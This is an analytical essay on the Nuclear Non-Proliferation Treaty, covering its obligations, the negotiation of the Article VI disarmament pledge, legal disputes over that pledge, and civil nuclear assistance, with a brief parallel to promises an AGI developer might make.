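# The nuclear powers' pledge to disarm, the charge of permanent monopoly, and what it predicts for a holder of AGI

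## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the complaint against it

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement on who may have nuclear weapons. It opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and entered into force in March 1970. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) counts 191 member states, nearly every state in the world. All but five have promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. The five (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) had tested nuclear weapons before the treaty opened, and they promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. They still have the weapons, and critics charge that the treaty has turned their head start into a permanent monopoly.

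### Two classes of states

Article IX of the treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Text of the Treaty*). Of the states that qualify, the United States tested first, in 1945, and China last, in 1964. Every other party to the treaty is a non-nuclear-weapon state.

The cutoff date had passed eighteen months before governments began to sign, so no other state could qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, seven years after the cutoff. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* points out that a state still outside the treaty can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. To do that, India would first have to give up its arsenal.

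### What each class promises

Under Article I, each of the five nuclear-weapon states promises not to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state build or obtain them. Under Article II, the non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to accept such weapons, make them, or seek help in making them.

Under Article III, every non-nuclear-weapon state agrees to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* describes a yearly cycle in which the agency gathers information about a state's nuclear programme, compares it with the government's declarations, plans and carries out checks, and draws a formal conclusion. According to the IAEA, inspectors compare a plant's records with the state's reports,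 verify the stock of material, take environmental samples, and leave tamper-proof seals and cameras behind. Many states have accepted an Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that lets inspectors see more places at short notice and look for undeclared material. Article III also bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or the special equipment for making it, to a non-nuclear-weapon state unless safeguards cover the material.

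In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks in the field, but it concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for only 75 of those states. For another 92, it could confirm this only for the material their governments had declared. A government can also deny the agency access, as Iran has done since American and Israeli forces attacked it. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a statement to the agency's board, records that the IAEA could therefore draw no conclusion for 2025 about material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium.

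Safeguards are voluntary for the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Each has offered to let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect facilities that the state chooses, and each may withdraw material from inspection under the terms of its offer. The treaty does not provide for inspecting their warheads.

Article IV sets out the practical benefits for non-nuclear-weapon states. All parties keep an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and agree to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties that are able to must also help others, especially developing countries.

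Article VI, the disarmament pledge, is a single sentence in which each party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race "at an early date", on nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty for general and complete disarmament, which would also cover other weapons. Lawyers and governments disagree about whether this requires the parties to disarm or only to negotiate.

Under Article VIII, an amendment to the treaty needs the approval of a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every other party that sits on the IAEA's board at the time. Any of the five can therefore block a proposal to add, say, a deadline for disarmament. An approved amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Article VIII also provides for a review conference, normally held every five years, at which parties examine how the treaty is working. It gives the conference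 no power to penalise anyone. Because the parties adopt texts by consensus, a few governments can block a text, as happened in May 2026 for the third conference in a row.

Article X lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests. The party judges this for itself, but it must explain its reasons to the other parties and to the UN Security Council, where the five hold the permanent seats. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported a debate in Tehran in mid-November about leaving the treaty. Ten days later, RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) quoted an Iranian member of parliament as saying that several withdrawal bills were ready and awaited the leadership's decision. Article X also gave the treaty an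 initial term of 25 years, after which the parties were to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they chose to extend it indefinitely.

### Who gives what, and when

The non-nuclear-weapon states give up nuclear weapons and open their civil nuclear industries to inspectors. An original member had to begin negotiating its safeguards agreement within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force, and the agreement had to take effect within eighteen months of the start of the talks. Article VI sets no such deadlines. Its phrase "at an early date" applies to ending the arms race, and its pledge on nuclear disarmament has no date at all.

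The five nuclear powers promise not to spread the bomb, to share civil nuclear technology and to negotiate on disarmament. The first promise seems a small sacrifice, since a state that has nuclear weapons usually gains by keeping them scarce. In return, almost all other states forgo nuclear weapons.

The non-nuclear-weapon states also benefit from one another's abstention, which accounts of the treaty as a deal between two camps tend to overlook. Argentina arguably gains more from knowing that Brazil has no bomb than from anything Washington or Moscow might do with theirs. Forecasts from the 1960s went as high as 25 or 30 nuclear-armed states within two decades. There are nine today, and Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), otherwise a gloomy assessment, calls the treaty's record on stopping the spread impressive by historical standards.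 Alliances and export controls also helped limit the spread, so it is unclear how much of that record is due to the treaty.

People who disagree about the complaint often disagree first about what the treaty is for. Some take its name at face value and see it as a treaty against proliferation, with civil energy and disarmament as secondary aims. Karim Haggag, director of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), instead describes a "grand bargain" in SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), in which other states go without nuclear forces if the nuclear-weapon states move towards disarmament. If Haggag is right, nuclear-weapon states that fail to disarm have not kept their side of the bargain. If disarmament was only ever a secondary aim, the non-nuclear-weapon states have had most of what they signed up for. Their grievance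 is then smaller, but it remains because the five nuclear-weapon states did make the promise.

### Five recognised holders, nine armed states

"Monopoly" is a loose word for what the five have. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists nine nuclear-armed states, the five plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, and estimates that they held about 12,187 warheads in total in January 2026. "Duopoly" is more accurate by number of warheads, since Russia and the United States hold around 83 per cent of the usable ones by SIPRI's estimate.

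India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, so they broke no promise under it by building nuclear weapons. (South Sudan, independent since 2011, is also outside the treaty but has no nuclear weapons.) India's stated objection, a version of the monopoly charge, is that the treaty divides the world into haves and have-nots according to who tested first, with no ethical basis for the division. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) still includes it among the 191 parties because the legality of the withdrawal remains in dispute. According to Euronews (2026), North Korea declared in May 2026 that the treaty would not bind it under any circumstances.

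Only the five have recognition, meaning that they can keep nuclear weapons and remain members in good standing of the treaty against their spread. Chatham House calls them the only countries permitted to possess nuclear weapons under the treaty. That accurately describes the treaty's effect, but no article grants them a right to possess the weapons. The ban in Article II does not apply to them, and Article VI points towards their eventual disarmament. Diplomats still dispute this. An early draft at the 2026 conference included the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not imply possessing the weapons indefinitely, but the United Nations lists it among the passages dropped by the final version.

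### A weak charge and a strong one

Two different accusations travel under the name of monopoly, and the evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

The weak form of the complaint is that the five have not kept their promise. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear-forces analyst at SIPRI, sees growing evidence that they are sidelining their disarmament commitments and in some respects "walking away" from them. Hanson (2026), writing for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, finds that modernised and growing arsenals, lapsed arms control agreements and the attack on Iran have deepened a sense of grievance among non-nuclear-weapon states, particularly in the Global South. In partial defence of the five, Russia and the United States have dismantled so many retired warheads since the Cold War that the world total fell year after year, although SIPRI expects that trend to reverse. If Article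 VI is only a promise to negotiate, a large arsenal also does not by itself prove a breach.

The strong form of the complaint is that the treaty gives the five nuclear-weapon states a lasting reason not to disarm. The reasoning is roughly that a government with nuclear weapons says it will give them up once it is safe, but it cannot be safe while another state might build a bomb in secret. In a world without nuclear weapons, a state that cheated and had ten of them would be enormously powerful. Some state is always under suspicion, so disarmament depends on a degree of success against proliferation that nobody has ever achieved, and every new suspect renews the case for waiting. On this account, the campaign against proliferation supplies the argument for postponing disarmament, even though the non-nuclear-weapon states joined the campaign partly to get disarmament.

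The strong form is hard to judge partly because the worry about cheats is reasonable. A government that sincerely waits for safer conditions will behave for decades like one that uses the conditions as an excuse. The five may also keep nuclear weapons because of one another. American advocates of deploying more warheads, for example, point to China's build-up. If that rivalry explains most of the behaviour, the five would have kept their weapons with or without a treaty, and nonproliferation is at most an additional argument. The strong form needs evidence that the fear of spread has itself made a difference, for instance that it led governments to put off reductions they would otherwise have made.

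### The commitment problem

Both forms of the charge rest on what economists and political scientists call a commitment problem, the difficulty of making a promise believable when whoever makes it will later have the power and the motive to break it. The problem is not specific to nuclear weapons. Suppose a builder asks a family for the full price of a new kitchen before he starts. He may be honest, but once he has been paid, he may be offered a better job across town, and the family will have nothing left to withhold. They can foresee this when they sign, so they have reason to doubt his promise even if they like him. The usual remedy is to pay in stages and hold back the last instalment until the work is done.

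The non-nuclear-weapon states had to keep their side of the bargain first. The closest thing they had to remaining leverage was the treaty's 25-year term, since they could in principle have refused to renew it on the old conditions. They gave that up in 1995, when the treaty was extended indefinitely. They can still leave under Article X, but leaving harms the state that does it and may frighten its neighbours more than it troubles the five nuclear powers. No court can compel the five to disarm, and each of them can veto action by the Security Council. After the 2026 conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, warned them that they were wrong to assume other states would go on honouring their side regardless, the United Nations reported. She could only appeal to them, because she had no means of enforcement.

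This history interests people who study artificial general intelligence (AGI) because they expect AGI developers to make a similar promise. AGI is AI that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks that people do, and more cheaply. An AGI holder is the state, coalition or company that controls the first AGI while others have none. While still developing AGI, the future holder needs other people's tolerance, and perhaps their chips, money or restraint, so it has good reason to promise that it will share the benefits or hand over control later. Once it has succeeded, it may need none of these things, and it could argue, quite possibly in good faith, that letting the technology spread would be too dangerous and that the handover must wait. The NPT offers nearly sixty years of evidence about how powerful states act after making such a promise. The parallel is clearly imperfect, because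 each of the treaty's five nuclear-weapon states has always had armed rivals, whereas an AGI holder would, at least for a time, have no equal.

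## How the disarmament pledge was written and what it binds states to do

The plan that grew into the NPT did not include disarmament. In December 1961 the UN General Assembly adopted an Irish resolution calling for an agreement in which nuclear states would agree to keep control of their weapons and other states would agree not to make or acquire any. Harries (2015), in *Disarmament as Politics*, explains that serious negotiation could not start until Washington and Moscow had disposed of an American plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, which took until late 1966.

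The bargaining took place mainly in Geneva, in the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, which the United States and the Soviet Union chaired together. Eight of its members, including India, Mexico and Sweden, belonged to neither bloc. In 1965 the General Assembly gave the committee five principles to work from. One was that the treaty should have an "acceptable balance" of obligations between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. Another was that it should be a step towards general and complete disarmament, and nuclear disarmament in particular.

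"General and complete disarmament" then meant abolishing weapons of mass destruction and cutting conventional forces worldwide. Officials in Washington and Moscow thought it practically impossible to negotiate, according to *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018), a collection of declassified American documents published by the National Security Archive (Briefing Book 629).

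The first American and Soviet drafts, in 1965, mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims without binding the parties. In his history *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, Timerbaev (1999), a Soviet diplomat who took part in some of the talks, credits the United Arab Republic (Egypt's name at the time) with the first request for a separate article. In March 1966 its delegate asked for a legal obligation on the nuclear powers to end the arms race and to reduce and eliminate their stocks.

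The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts on 24 August 1967 that still mentioned disarmament only in the preamble. One paragraph there, which the Soviet negotiator Alexei Roshchin had offered two weeks earlier, referred to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament, and lawyers still argue over the words "pursuant to".

### Why the package deals failed

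India and Sweden had wanted far more than a preamble, and in 1965 they proposed a package to the UN Disarmament Commission that would tie nonproliferation to measures by the nuclear powers. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Shaker 1980), a detailed history by a member of the Egyptian delegation in Geneva, lists the measures: security guarantees for non-nuclear states, a freeze on making nuclear weapons, a ban on all nuclear tests, and an end to the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for bombs. The deal would have eased the commitment problem, because the nuclear powers would have given something up at the same time as the other states.

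The superpowers refused, arguing that a package would bring their long-running disagreements about these measures, chiefly over which should come first and how to verify them, into a treaty that was otherwise within reach. They also denied that they owed the others compensation, since a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons would make the non-nuclear states safer than anyone else. Some American allies added that nobody could expect stronger commitments while France and China stayed away from disarmament talks. Shaker calls this last argument fictitious. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed the partial test ban of 1963 without either country, and they signed the first strategic arms agreements without them in 1972.

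The argument about delay was better, and several governments that sincerely wanted disarmament accepted it. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Sixth Meeting* (1967), Canada's delegate, E. L. M. Burns, said that if five people had smallpox, nobody would wait for them to recover before vaccinating everyone else. The comparison flatters the five nuclear powers, which had chosen to acquire their weapons. But Burns was right that stopping the spread was valuable in itself, and that a state without the bomb stood to lose a great deal if the talks collapsed.

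The non-nuclear states had little leverage. They could threaten not to sign, but the superpowers knew that most of them feared a neighbour's bomb more than they resented an unfair treaty. Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, said that insisting on specific disarmament measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a nonproliferation treaty. In February 1968 Sweden also gave way. Its delegation conceded that states could hardly bind themselves legally to reach agreements, and that a list of measures would be counterproductive. Harries regards this as the key concession, because afterwards the delegates stopped arguing about adding concrete commitments and argued about how to make a general one credible.

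### "Second class status"

Although the superpowers had most of the bargaining power, they conceded a disarmament article, mainly because they needed other states to sign the treaty and their own allies were uneasy.

On 5 April 1967 Henry Owen, who headed the State Department's Policy Planning Council, sent the Secretary of State a memo on how to persuade non-nuclear countries to join the non-proliferation treaty. He listed the "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status" among their concerns. Owen's modest remedies, as Burr records them, were a stronger preamble and an urgent study of old American disarmament proposals to see whether new technology allowed fresh ones. Adrian Fisher, the deputy head of the American disarmament agency, agreed that evidence of serious intent would help, and he also thought the preamble could provide it.

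Owen had in mind countries such as West Germany and Japan as much as the non-aligned countries. The West German politician Franz Josef Strauss called the treaty "a new Versailles", after the peace the victors imposed on Germany in 1919. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told American officials in May 1967 that it would be difficult to convince others to join unless the nuclear countries committed to scaling down and eventually disarming. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, offered him a statement of intentions and a conference to review progress. In September, Secretary of State Dean Rusk told Miki that he could not accept disarmament as a legal requirement.

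These allies wanted the article largely for political reasons, because a government about to renounce the bomb for good had to tell its voters that the inequality was temporary. They were not asking the United States to give up its nuclear weapons, at least not soon. Harries points out that West Germany was at the same time pressing for more say in NATO's nuclear defence, and that Japan was negotiating with Washington about extended deterrence, the promise to defend an ally with nuclear weapons if necessary. Similarly, Shaker describes the demand of the non-aligned states, most of which could not have built a bomb anyway, as a matter of principle more than of security, and adds that analysts often miss this.

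*Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes that British negotiators and their counterparts gave the disarmament article little attention compared with nuclear sharing in NATO and the inspection of civil plants. The article became famous later, through the decades of argument that followed.

### Mexico's article and the final text

Castañeda presented Mexico's proposal on 19 September 1967. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1967) contains his speech, which is the best guide to what the pledge originally meant because he wrote the pledge's central phrase, to "pursue negotiations in good faith".

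He said the nuclear powers could not promise to conclude disarmament agreements with one another, since no government can guarantee the consent of the others, but they could promise to try. He therefore proposed moving the disarmament aims out of the preamble and turning them into a duty to negotiate. He admitted that this would be an "imperfect obligation", because no sanctions would back it, but he thought it would still be more than a statement of intention.

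Burns, however, doubted that a duty to negotiate for some purpose was really better than a declaration that one intends to achieve it. His doubt deserves more attention than it has had, because a government that has promised only to negotiate can keep its weapons and point to the talks, while one that declared an intention to disarm would at least have visibly failed to do what it said. Canada nevertheless had no objection to Mexico's article if the nuclear powers would accept it.

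Other delegations wanted to go further. Romania proposed that the nuclear powers undertake to adopt specific measures and that, if they had adopted none within five years of the treaty coming into force, the parties review the situation and decide what to do. Brazil proposed a duty to negotiate, and numbered the article II-A so that it would directly follow the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and balance it.

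The superpowers added Article VI to their revised drafts of 18 January 1968. They kept Mexico's phrase about good faith and removed most of the text around it. The table compares Mexico's proposal with the text that governments signed in July.

| | Mexico, September 1967 | Article VI as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Each nuclear-weapon state | Each party |
| Aim of the negotiations | "to arrive at further agreements" | "effective measures" |
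| Pace | "with all speed and perseverance" | "at an early date", for ending the arms race only |
| Nuclear measures | A ban on all tests; an end to manufacture; liquidation of stockpiles; elimination of weapons and their means of delivery | An end to the nuclear arms race; nuclear disarmament |
| General and complete disarmament | Negotiation of a treaty | Negotiation of a treaty |

The biggest loss was the list of measures. With the list, a critic in 1975 could have checked whether the five were negotiating an end to the manufacture of nuclear weapons. The phrase "effective measures" is too vague for that check. The Soviet delegate defended the omission by arguing that governments disagreed so much about each measure that naming any would obstruct the treaty. Some non-aligned delegates agreed, and Egypt's delegate did not want to overload the article with detail.

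The change from "each nuclear-weapon State" to "each of the Parties" looked harmless at the time, since both superpowers admitted that the main responsibility was theirs. But at the first review conference, in 1975, the nuclear-weapon states argued that every party shared responsibility for disarmament. Shaker also sees an advantage in the wording, because it entitles other states to press for results and ask for a seat at the talks. In practice, the Americans and Soviets negotiated their strategic arms agreements alone, and several non-aligned governments complained that they did not even receive regular reports.

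Sweden restored some of the pledge's strength. On 8 February 1968 its delegation proposed adding "at an early date" after the reference to the arms race and "nuclear" before "disarmament". The January draft had said only "disarmament", which could have meant disarmament of any kind. Sweden also secured a paragraph in the preamble recalling an earlier promise to seek an end to all nuclear tests. Britain suggested small changes of wording, and the superpowers accepted the result in their joint draft of 11 March. They rejected the other proposals. Romania took its five-year demand to a meeting of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance to which it belonged, where the Soviet Union rejected it as a threat to the whole treaty.

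According to Timerbaev, late in the negotiations, on 31 May 1968, the Soviet diplomat Vasily Kuznetsov asked his American counterpart, Arthur Goldberg, whether Washington would make the article more specific by adding words about limiting the development of nuclear weapons, liquidating all stocks and eliminating the means of delivery. The Americans objected, and the Soviets did not insist because they wanted the treaty finished. It is hard to know how serious the offer was, because the Soviet government had opposed the same kind of detail for two years.

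Many governments that disliked the result supported it anyway. The UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1576th Meeting* (1968) records Sudan's delegate saying that he would have preferred a promise by the nuclear powers to restrict the production and deployment of their weapons. He still sponsored the resolution in favour of the treaty because he feared that delay might leave the world without one. The sponsors had strengthened the resolution by adding a request that the nuclear-weapon states pursue negotiations on disarmament. The General Assembly adopted it on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions.

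### What the non-nuclear states had instead of a deadline

Since the article had no deadline and no penalty, the non-nuclear states looked for leverage elsewhere in the treaty. Their most useful gain was a limit on the treaty's duration. Several American allies had objected to a permanent treaty. The West German chancellor, Kurt Georg Kiesinger, said he owed it to younger Germans not to sign one. Italy's ambassador, Roberto Caracciolo, called it an "iron corset" and said he would prefer steel, which bends. Italy suggested a term of fifteen years. American officials thought that was too short and doubted that Moscow would accept less than twenty or twenty-five years.

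The compromise was an initial term of 25 years. Harries calls it a political pressure valve because it let governments present their renunciation of the bomb as at least somewhat conditional. They could do so until 1995, when they made the treaty permanent.

The review conference was supposed to apply pressure in the meantime. British officials, preparing to persuade the West Germans to accept the treaty, wrote that it would let the non-nuclear states "hold a pistol to the heads of the nuclear", but the conference cannot punish anyone. Miki saw it as a way for the non-nuclear states to satisfy themselves that the nuclear powers were keeping their word.

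Burns warned that if the nuclear powers did not stop adding to their stocks within a few years, some states able to build the bomb would invoke the withdrawal clause, whatever the treaty said about disarmament. Fred Mulley, a British foreign office minister, told the committee that the treaty would not last without some progress on disarmament. Goldberg, speaking for the United States, said its survival would depend in large part on the success of the negotiations that Article VI required.

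These statements matter to the charge of bad faith. Nobody in 1968 promised disarmament by a certain date, and every competent diplomat must have known that. But the nuclear powers did encourage the other states to expect progress, and they offered the risk of the treaty's collapse as the guarantee. If non-nuclear states would leave an unfair treaty, the five had a reason to keep their word. The guarantee was much weaker if those states would stay regardless because they needed the treaty for their own safety.

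### India's refusal

India did not accept the compromise. Its ambassador, V. C. Trivedi, argued that the superpowers had defined the problem to suit themselves. He understood proliferation to include the nuclear powers' production of more weapons for their own use. He therefore proposed that no country make nuclear weapons from then on, and that the nuclear powers take on a solemn duty to negotiate real cuts in their existing stocks. He said the General Assembly's call for a step towards disarmament was not meant as a "pious preambular platitude".

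Burns disputed Trivedi's definition. He reviewed the UN resolutions from 1959 onwards and concluded that they had always been about the number of states with nuclear weapons, never the number of weapons. Burns was probably right about the history of the term, but Trivedi's complaint about balance did not depend on it, because the General Assembly had separately asked for an acceptable balance of obligations.

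India was concerned about its security as well as fairness. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear weapon two years later, and American officials doubted that India would join without some kind of security guarantee. In June 1968, the superpowers and Britain offered a Security Council resolution. It recognised that a nuclear attack on a non-nuclear state would require the Council to act at once, and it welcomed the three governments' stated intention to help a victim that belonged to the treaty. Shaker points out that help would not be automatic and might come too late, and that any permanent member of the Council could veto action. India abstained from the vote.

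India also wanted to keep the right to set off nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes such as digging canals. The treaty forbids this to non-nuclear-weapon states because the devices are technically no different from bombs. India called its 1974 test a peaceful nuclear explosion. Harries writes that India was already moving towards nuclear weapons by the mid-1960s, and notes that some of the states that pressed hardest for disarmament had nuclear ambitions of their own. These are good reasons to doubt that a better Article VI would have brought India into the treaty, but they do not refute Trivedi's argument, which Sweden had also made and which persuaded many governments that did not want a bomb.

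### A duty to negotiate or a duty to succeed

Lawyers have long disputed whether Article VI contains an obligation of conduct or an obligation of result. A doctor who must treat a patient competently but does not promise a cure has an obligation of conduct. Under an obligation of result, a carrier who agrees to deliver a parcel breaks the contract if it never arrives.

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, answered a question from the General Assembly about whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split evenly on the main part of their answer, and the president had to use his casting vote. But they added, unanimously, that there is an obligation to pursue in good faith and "bring to a conclusion" negotiations on nuclear disarmament. They based this on Article VI, which they said requires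 a precise result, nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, as well as negotiations.

The best-known criticism of that view is Christopher Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007). Ford argues that the article should be read literally and requires states only to pursue negotiations in good faith. He also finds that the United States has an excellent record of compliance, though readers may want to consider that he was the American government's special representative for nuclear nonproliferation when he published the paper.

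Some of Ford's objections concern the court's authority. Advisory opinions do not bind states. Nobody had asked the judges to interpret Article VI, so their remarks were a dictum, a comment on a matter outside the case. In making them, the judges perhaps exceeded their powers. Ford cites one of the judges, Stephen Schwebel, in support. These are fair points about how much weight the passage carries, but they do not show that the court misread the treaty, and every judge, including Schwebel, voted for the paragraph.

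The argument from the wording is stronger. In Articles I to III the parties undertake outright to do, or not to do, particular things. The same drafters could easily have written that the parties shall conclude disarmament agreements, but they wrote "pursue" instead. Ford adds that one party cannot conclude a negotiation by itself. If Russia negotiated honestly and the United States refused every proposal, the court's reading would seem to put both in breach.

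A defender of the court can reply to this last point that a shared duty to reach a result is still a duty, and that judges could hold responsible whichever state blocked the result. That rule is workable, but a judge applying it would again have to ask who had negotiated in good faith, which is Ford's test.

The drafting record supports him even more clearly. Castañeda, who wrote the phrase, said explicitly that the nuclear powers could not undertake to conclude agreements, and Sweden conceded this. The superpowers rejected Romania's attempt to require measures and dropped Mexico's reference to arriving at agreements. Gerard Smith, an American negotiator, later testified that the article "does not require us to achieve any disarmament agreement". Hardly anyone in the Geneva talks seems to have believed they were accepting the obligation that the court found in the text 28 years later.

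In *Interpreting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2011), the American law professor Daniel Joyner starts from the treaty's purpose. He gives nonproliferation, peaceful use and disarmament equal legal standing, and accuses the nuclear-weapon states of reading the treaty as though nonproliferation outranked the other two. His method has a solid basis in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which lawyers interpret a treaty's words in context and in light of its object and purpose, and use the drafting history mainly to confirm a meaning or settle an ambiguity. A judge who followed that order would give less weight to the Geneva speeches than Ford does. The treaty's purpose can help to decide what good faith requires, though it cannot add a verb that the drafters left out.

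Other critics of Ford rely on later promises, above all the "unequivocal undertaking" that the five nuclear-weapon states gave in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Ford replies that the parties adopted this as policy and did not intend to change the law.

Ford goes too far in minimizing what "pursue" requires. He maintains that a state might comply even if no negotiations take place, provided that others are at fault. He also accepts that a state would comply if it sought talks in good faith while remaining in a spiralling arms race, whereas a state that ended the race without seeking talks technically might not. He admits that the second state's course would be preferable, and suggests that its success would remove the subject from the agenda.

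International courts have long asked for more than this from states that promise to negotiate. In a 1931 case about a railway between Lithuania and Poland, the predecessor of today's court held that such states must pursue talks as far as possible with a view to an agreement, although they need not reach one. In 1969 the present court said that negotiations must be meaningful, which they are not if one side insists on its own position without considering any change to it. Shaker reports a similar view among the delegates in Geneva, who saw negotiation as a means to early and concrete results.

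The most defensible reading therefore lies between Ford's and the court's. Article VI obliges the five to make and consider serious proposals, but not to have disarmed by now or ever to succeed. A government that had decided to keep its nuclear weapons permanently, whatever others offered, would be in breach. Such a decision would be hard to prove, however. Ford calls the judgement of good faith subjective and observes that no country would admit to negotiating in bad faith.

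### The link to general disarmament

The preamble could weaken the pledge further, because it refers to eliminating nuclear arsenals "pursuant to" a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Ford infers that the nuclear powers need not give up all their nuclear weapons until the world has agreed on such a treaty, and that other states must first help ease international tension. Washington and Moscow already considered such a treaty unattainable in 1967.

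Castañeda warned the committee that the wording of the preamble would make each nuclear measure entirely conditional on general disarmament, and he drafted his article to separate the two. Article VI keeps them separate by listing nuclear disarmament first and then, after a comma and an "and", a treaty on general and complete disarmament. Shaker concludes that the parties can and should negotiate nuclear measures without waiting for that treaty.

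But the superpowers left the old paragraph in the preamble, so each side has a text to quote. An article normally counts for more than a preamble, and Article VI would hardly need to mention nuclear disarmament separately if it were only part of a general disarmament treaty. Ford's narrower claim that nothing in the treaty says nuclear disarmament must come first is better supported.

He also uses the general clause against his critics. It binds every party, and almost no government has seriously tried to negotiate general disarmament, so he argues that if the United States is in breach of Article VI, nearly everyone else is too. He adds that a duty to end the nuclear arms race includes a duty to prevent new ones, and hence to act firmly against states such as Iran and North Korea. On his reading, the disarmament pledge is a further reason to enforce nonproliferation. The delegates who asked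 for the article in 1967 wanted it to balance their own renunciation of nuclear weapons, and they would have been surprised by this use of it.

### The Marshall Islands go to court

The Marshall Islands, a Pacific country where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, tried to get a binding ruling. On 24 April 2014 it filed applications at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. The court can hear a case only if both sides accept its jurisdiction. Britain, India and Pakistan had made general declarations accepting it in advance. The other six would have had to agree, and none did.

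The Marshall Islands based its case against Britain on Article VI. India and Pakistan had never joined the treaty, so the cases against them relied on customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind all states because states generally follow them as law. The Marshall Islands argued that the duty to negotiate disarmament had become such a rule, citing the 1996 opinion, in which the judges had not expressly limited the duty to the treaty's members.

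The court never ruled on these questions. On 5 October 2016 it dismissed all three cases because no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. A dispute exists, the majority said, only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant positively opposed its views. The Marshall Islands pointed to a speech its delegate had given two months before filing, at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend. The delegate had said that states with nuclear arsenals were failing to fulfil their legal obligations. The majority found the speech too general because it did not say what any particular country had done wrong.

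The judges upheld the objections of India and Pakistan by nine votes to seven. They split eight to eight on Britain's objection, and the president, Ronny Abraham of France, upheld it with his casting vote. All six judges from nuclear-armed states voted for Britain's objection. Several of the dissenters, including James Crawford of Australia, protested that the court had not previously required this kind of awareness. Because the court found that there was no dispute, it did not rule on the merits, and the dismissals left the meaning of Article VI unchanged.

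The Marshall Islands also lost a suit against the United States in American federal court. In 2017 the appeals court held that judges could not enforce Article VI directly as domestic law and that disarmament talks were a political matter for the other branches of government.

The ruling in The Hague seemed to let a government send Britain a formal complaint, wait for it to disagree, and file again. In February 2017 Britain closed off that route. It amended its declaration to exclude any claim connected with nuclear disarmament or nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear-weapon states also accept the court's jurisdiction and take part in the case.

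## Access to peaceful nuclear technology as payment

The treaty gave the non-nuclear-weapon states no date for disarmament, but they could expect its other benefit, civil nuclear technology, soon after they joined. Article IV confirms the right to develop nuclear energy and offers help, though on weaker terms than some of the states it was meant to help wanted.

Mexico, whose amendments also produced the disarmament article, proposed in 1967 that states able to help should have a "duty" to contribute to nuclear development elsewhere. A developing country could have read that as a legal claim on the suppliers' reactors, fuel and money, and the superpowers did not want such an obligation. In the signed text, which UNODA publishes, the parties "undertake to facilitate" exchange, and those in a position to help "shall also co-operate in contributing". A government can facilitate trade just by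 granting an export licence, without lending the buyer money or agreeing to sell any particular machine.

*International Nuclear Controls* (NuclearPolicy101, 2021), a set of lecture notes critical of civil nuclear exports, overstates the obligation to share peaceful technology by describing it as "without reservation". Article III forbids the export of nuclear material without safeguards. But the notes are correct that the negotiators left the "inalienable" right largely undefined on the point that matters most, the making of fuels that can also be used in bombs.

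### Clinics, crops and reactors

Much of the help is for uses other than electricity. Through its technical cooperation programme, the IAEA trains staff and supplies equipment for radiotherapy, plant breeding, water studies and pest control. In one pest-control method, technicians sterilise male insects with radiation and release them to mate without producing offspring. This method helped rid Zanzibar's main island of the tsetse fly in the 1990s.

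The programme is small. In the mid-2020s its main fund had a target of about €100 million a year, to be divided among some 150 countries and territories, and contributions are voluntary. The agency pays for safeguards mostly from its regular budget, to which members must contribute. Developing countries have complained for decades that inspections have secure funding while assistance depends on donors' goodwill.

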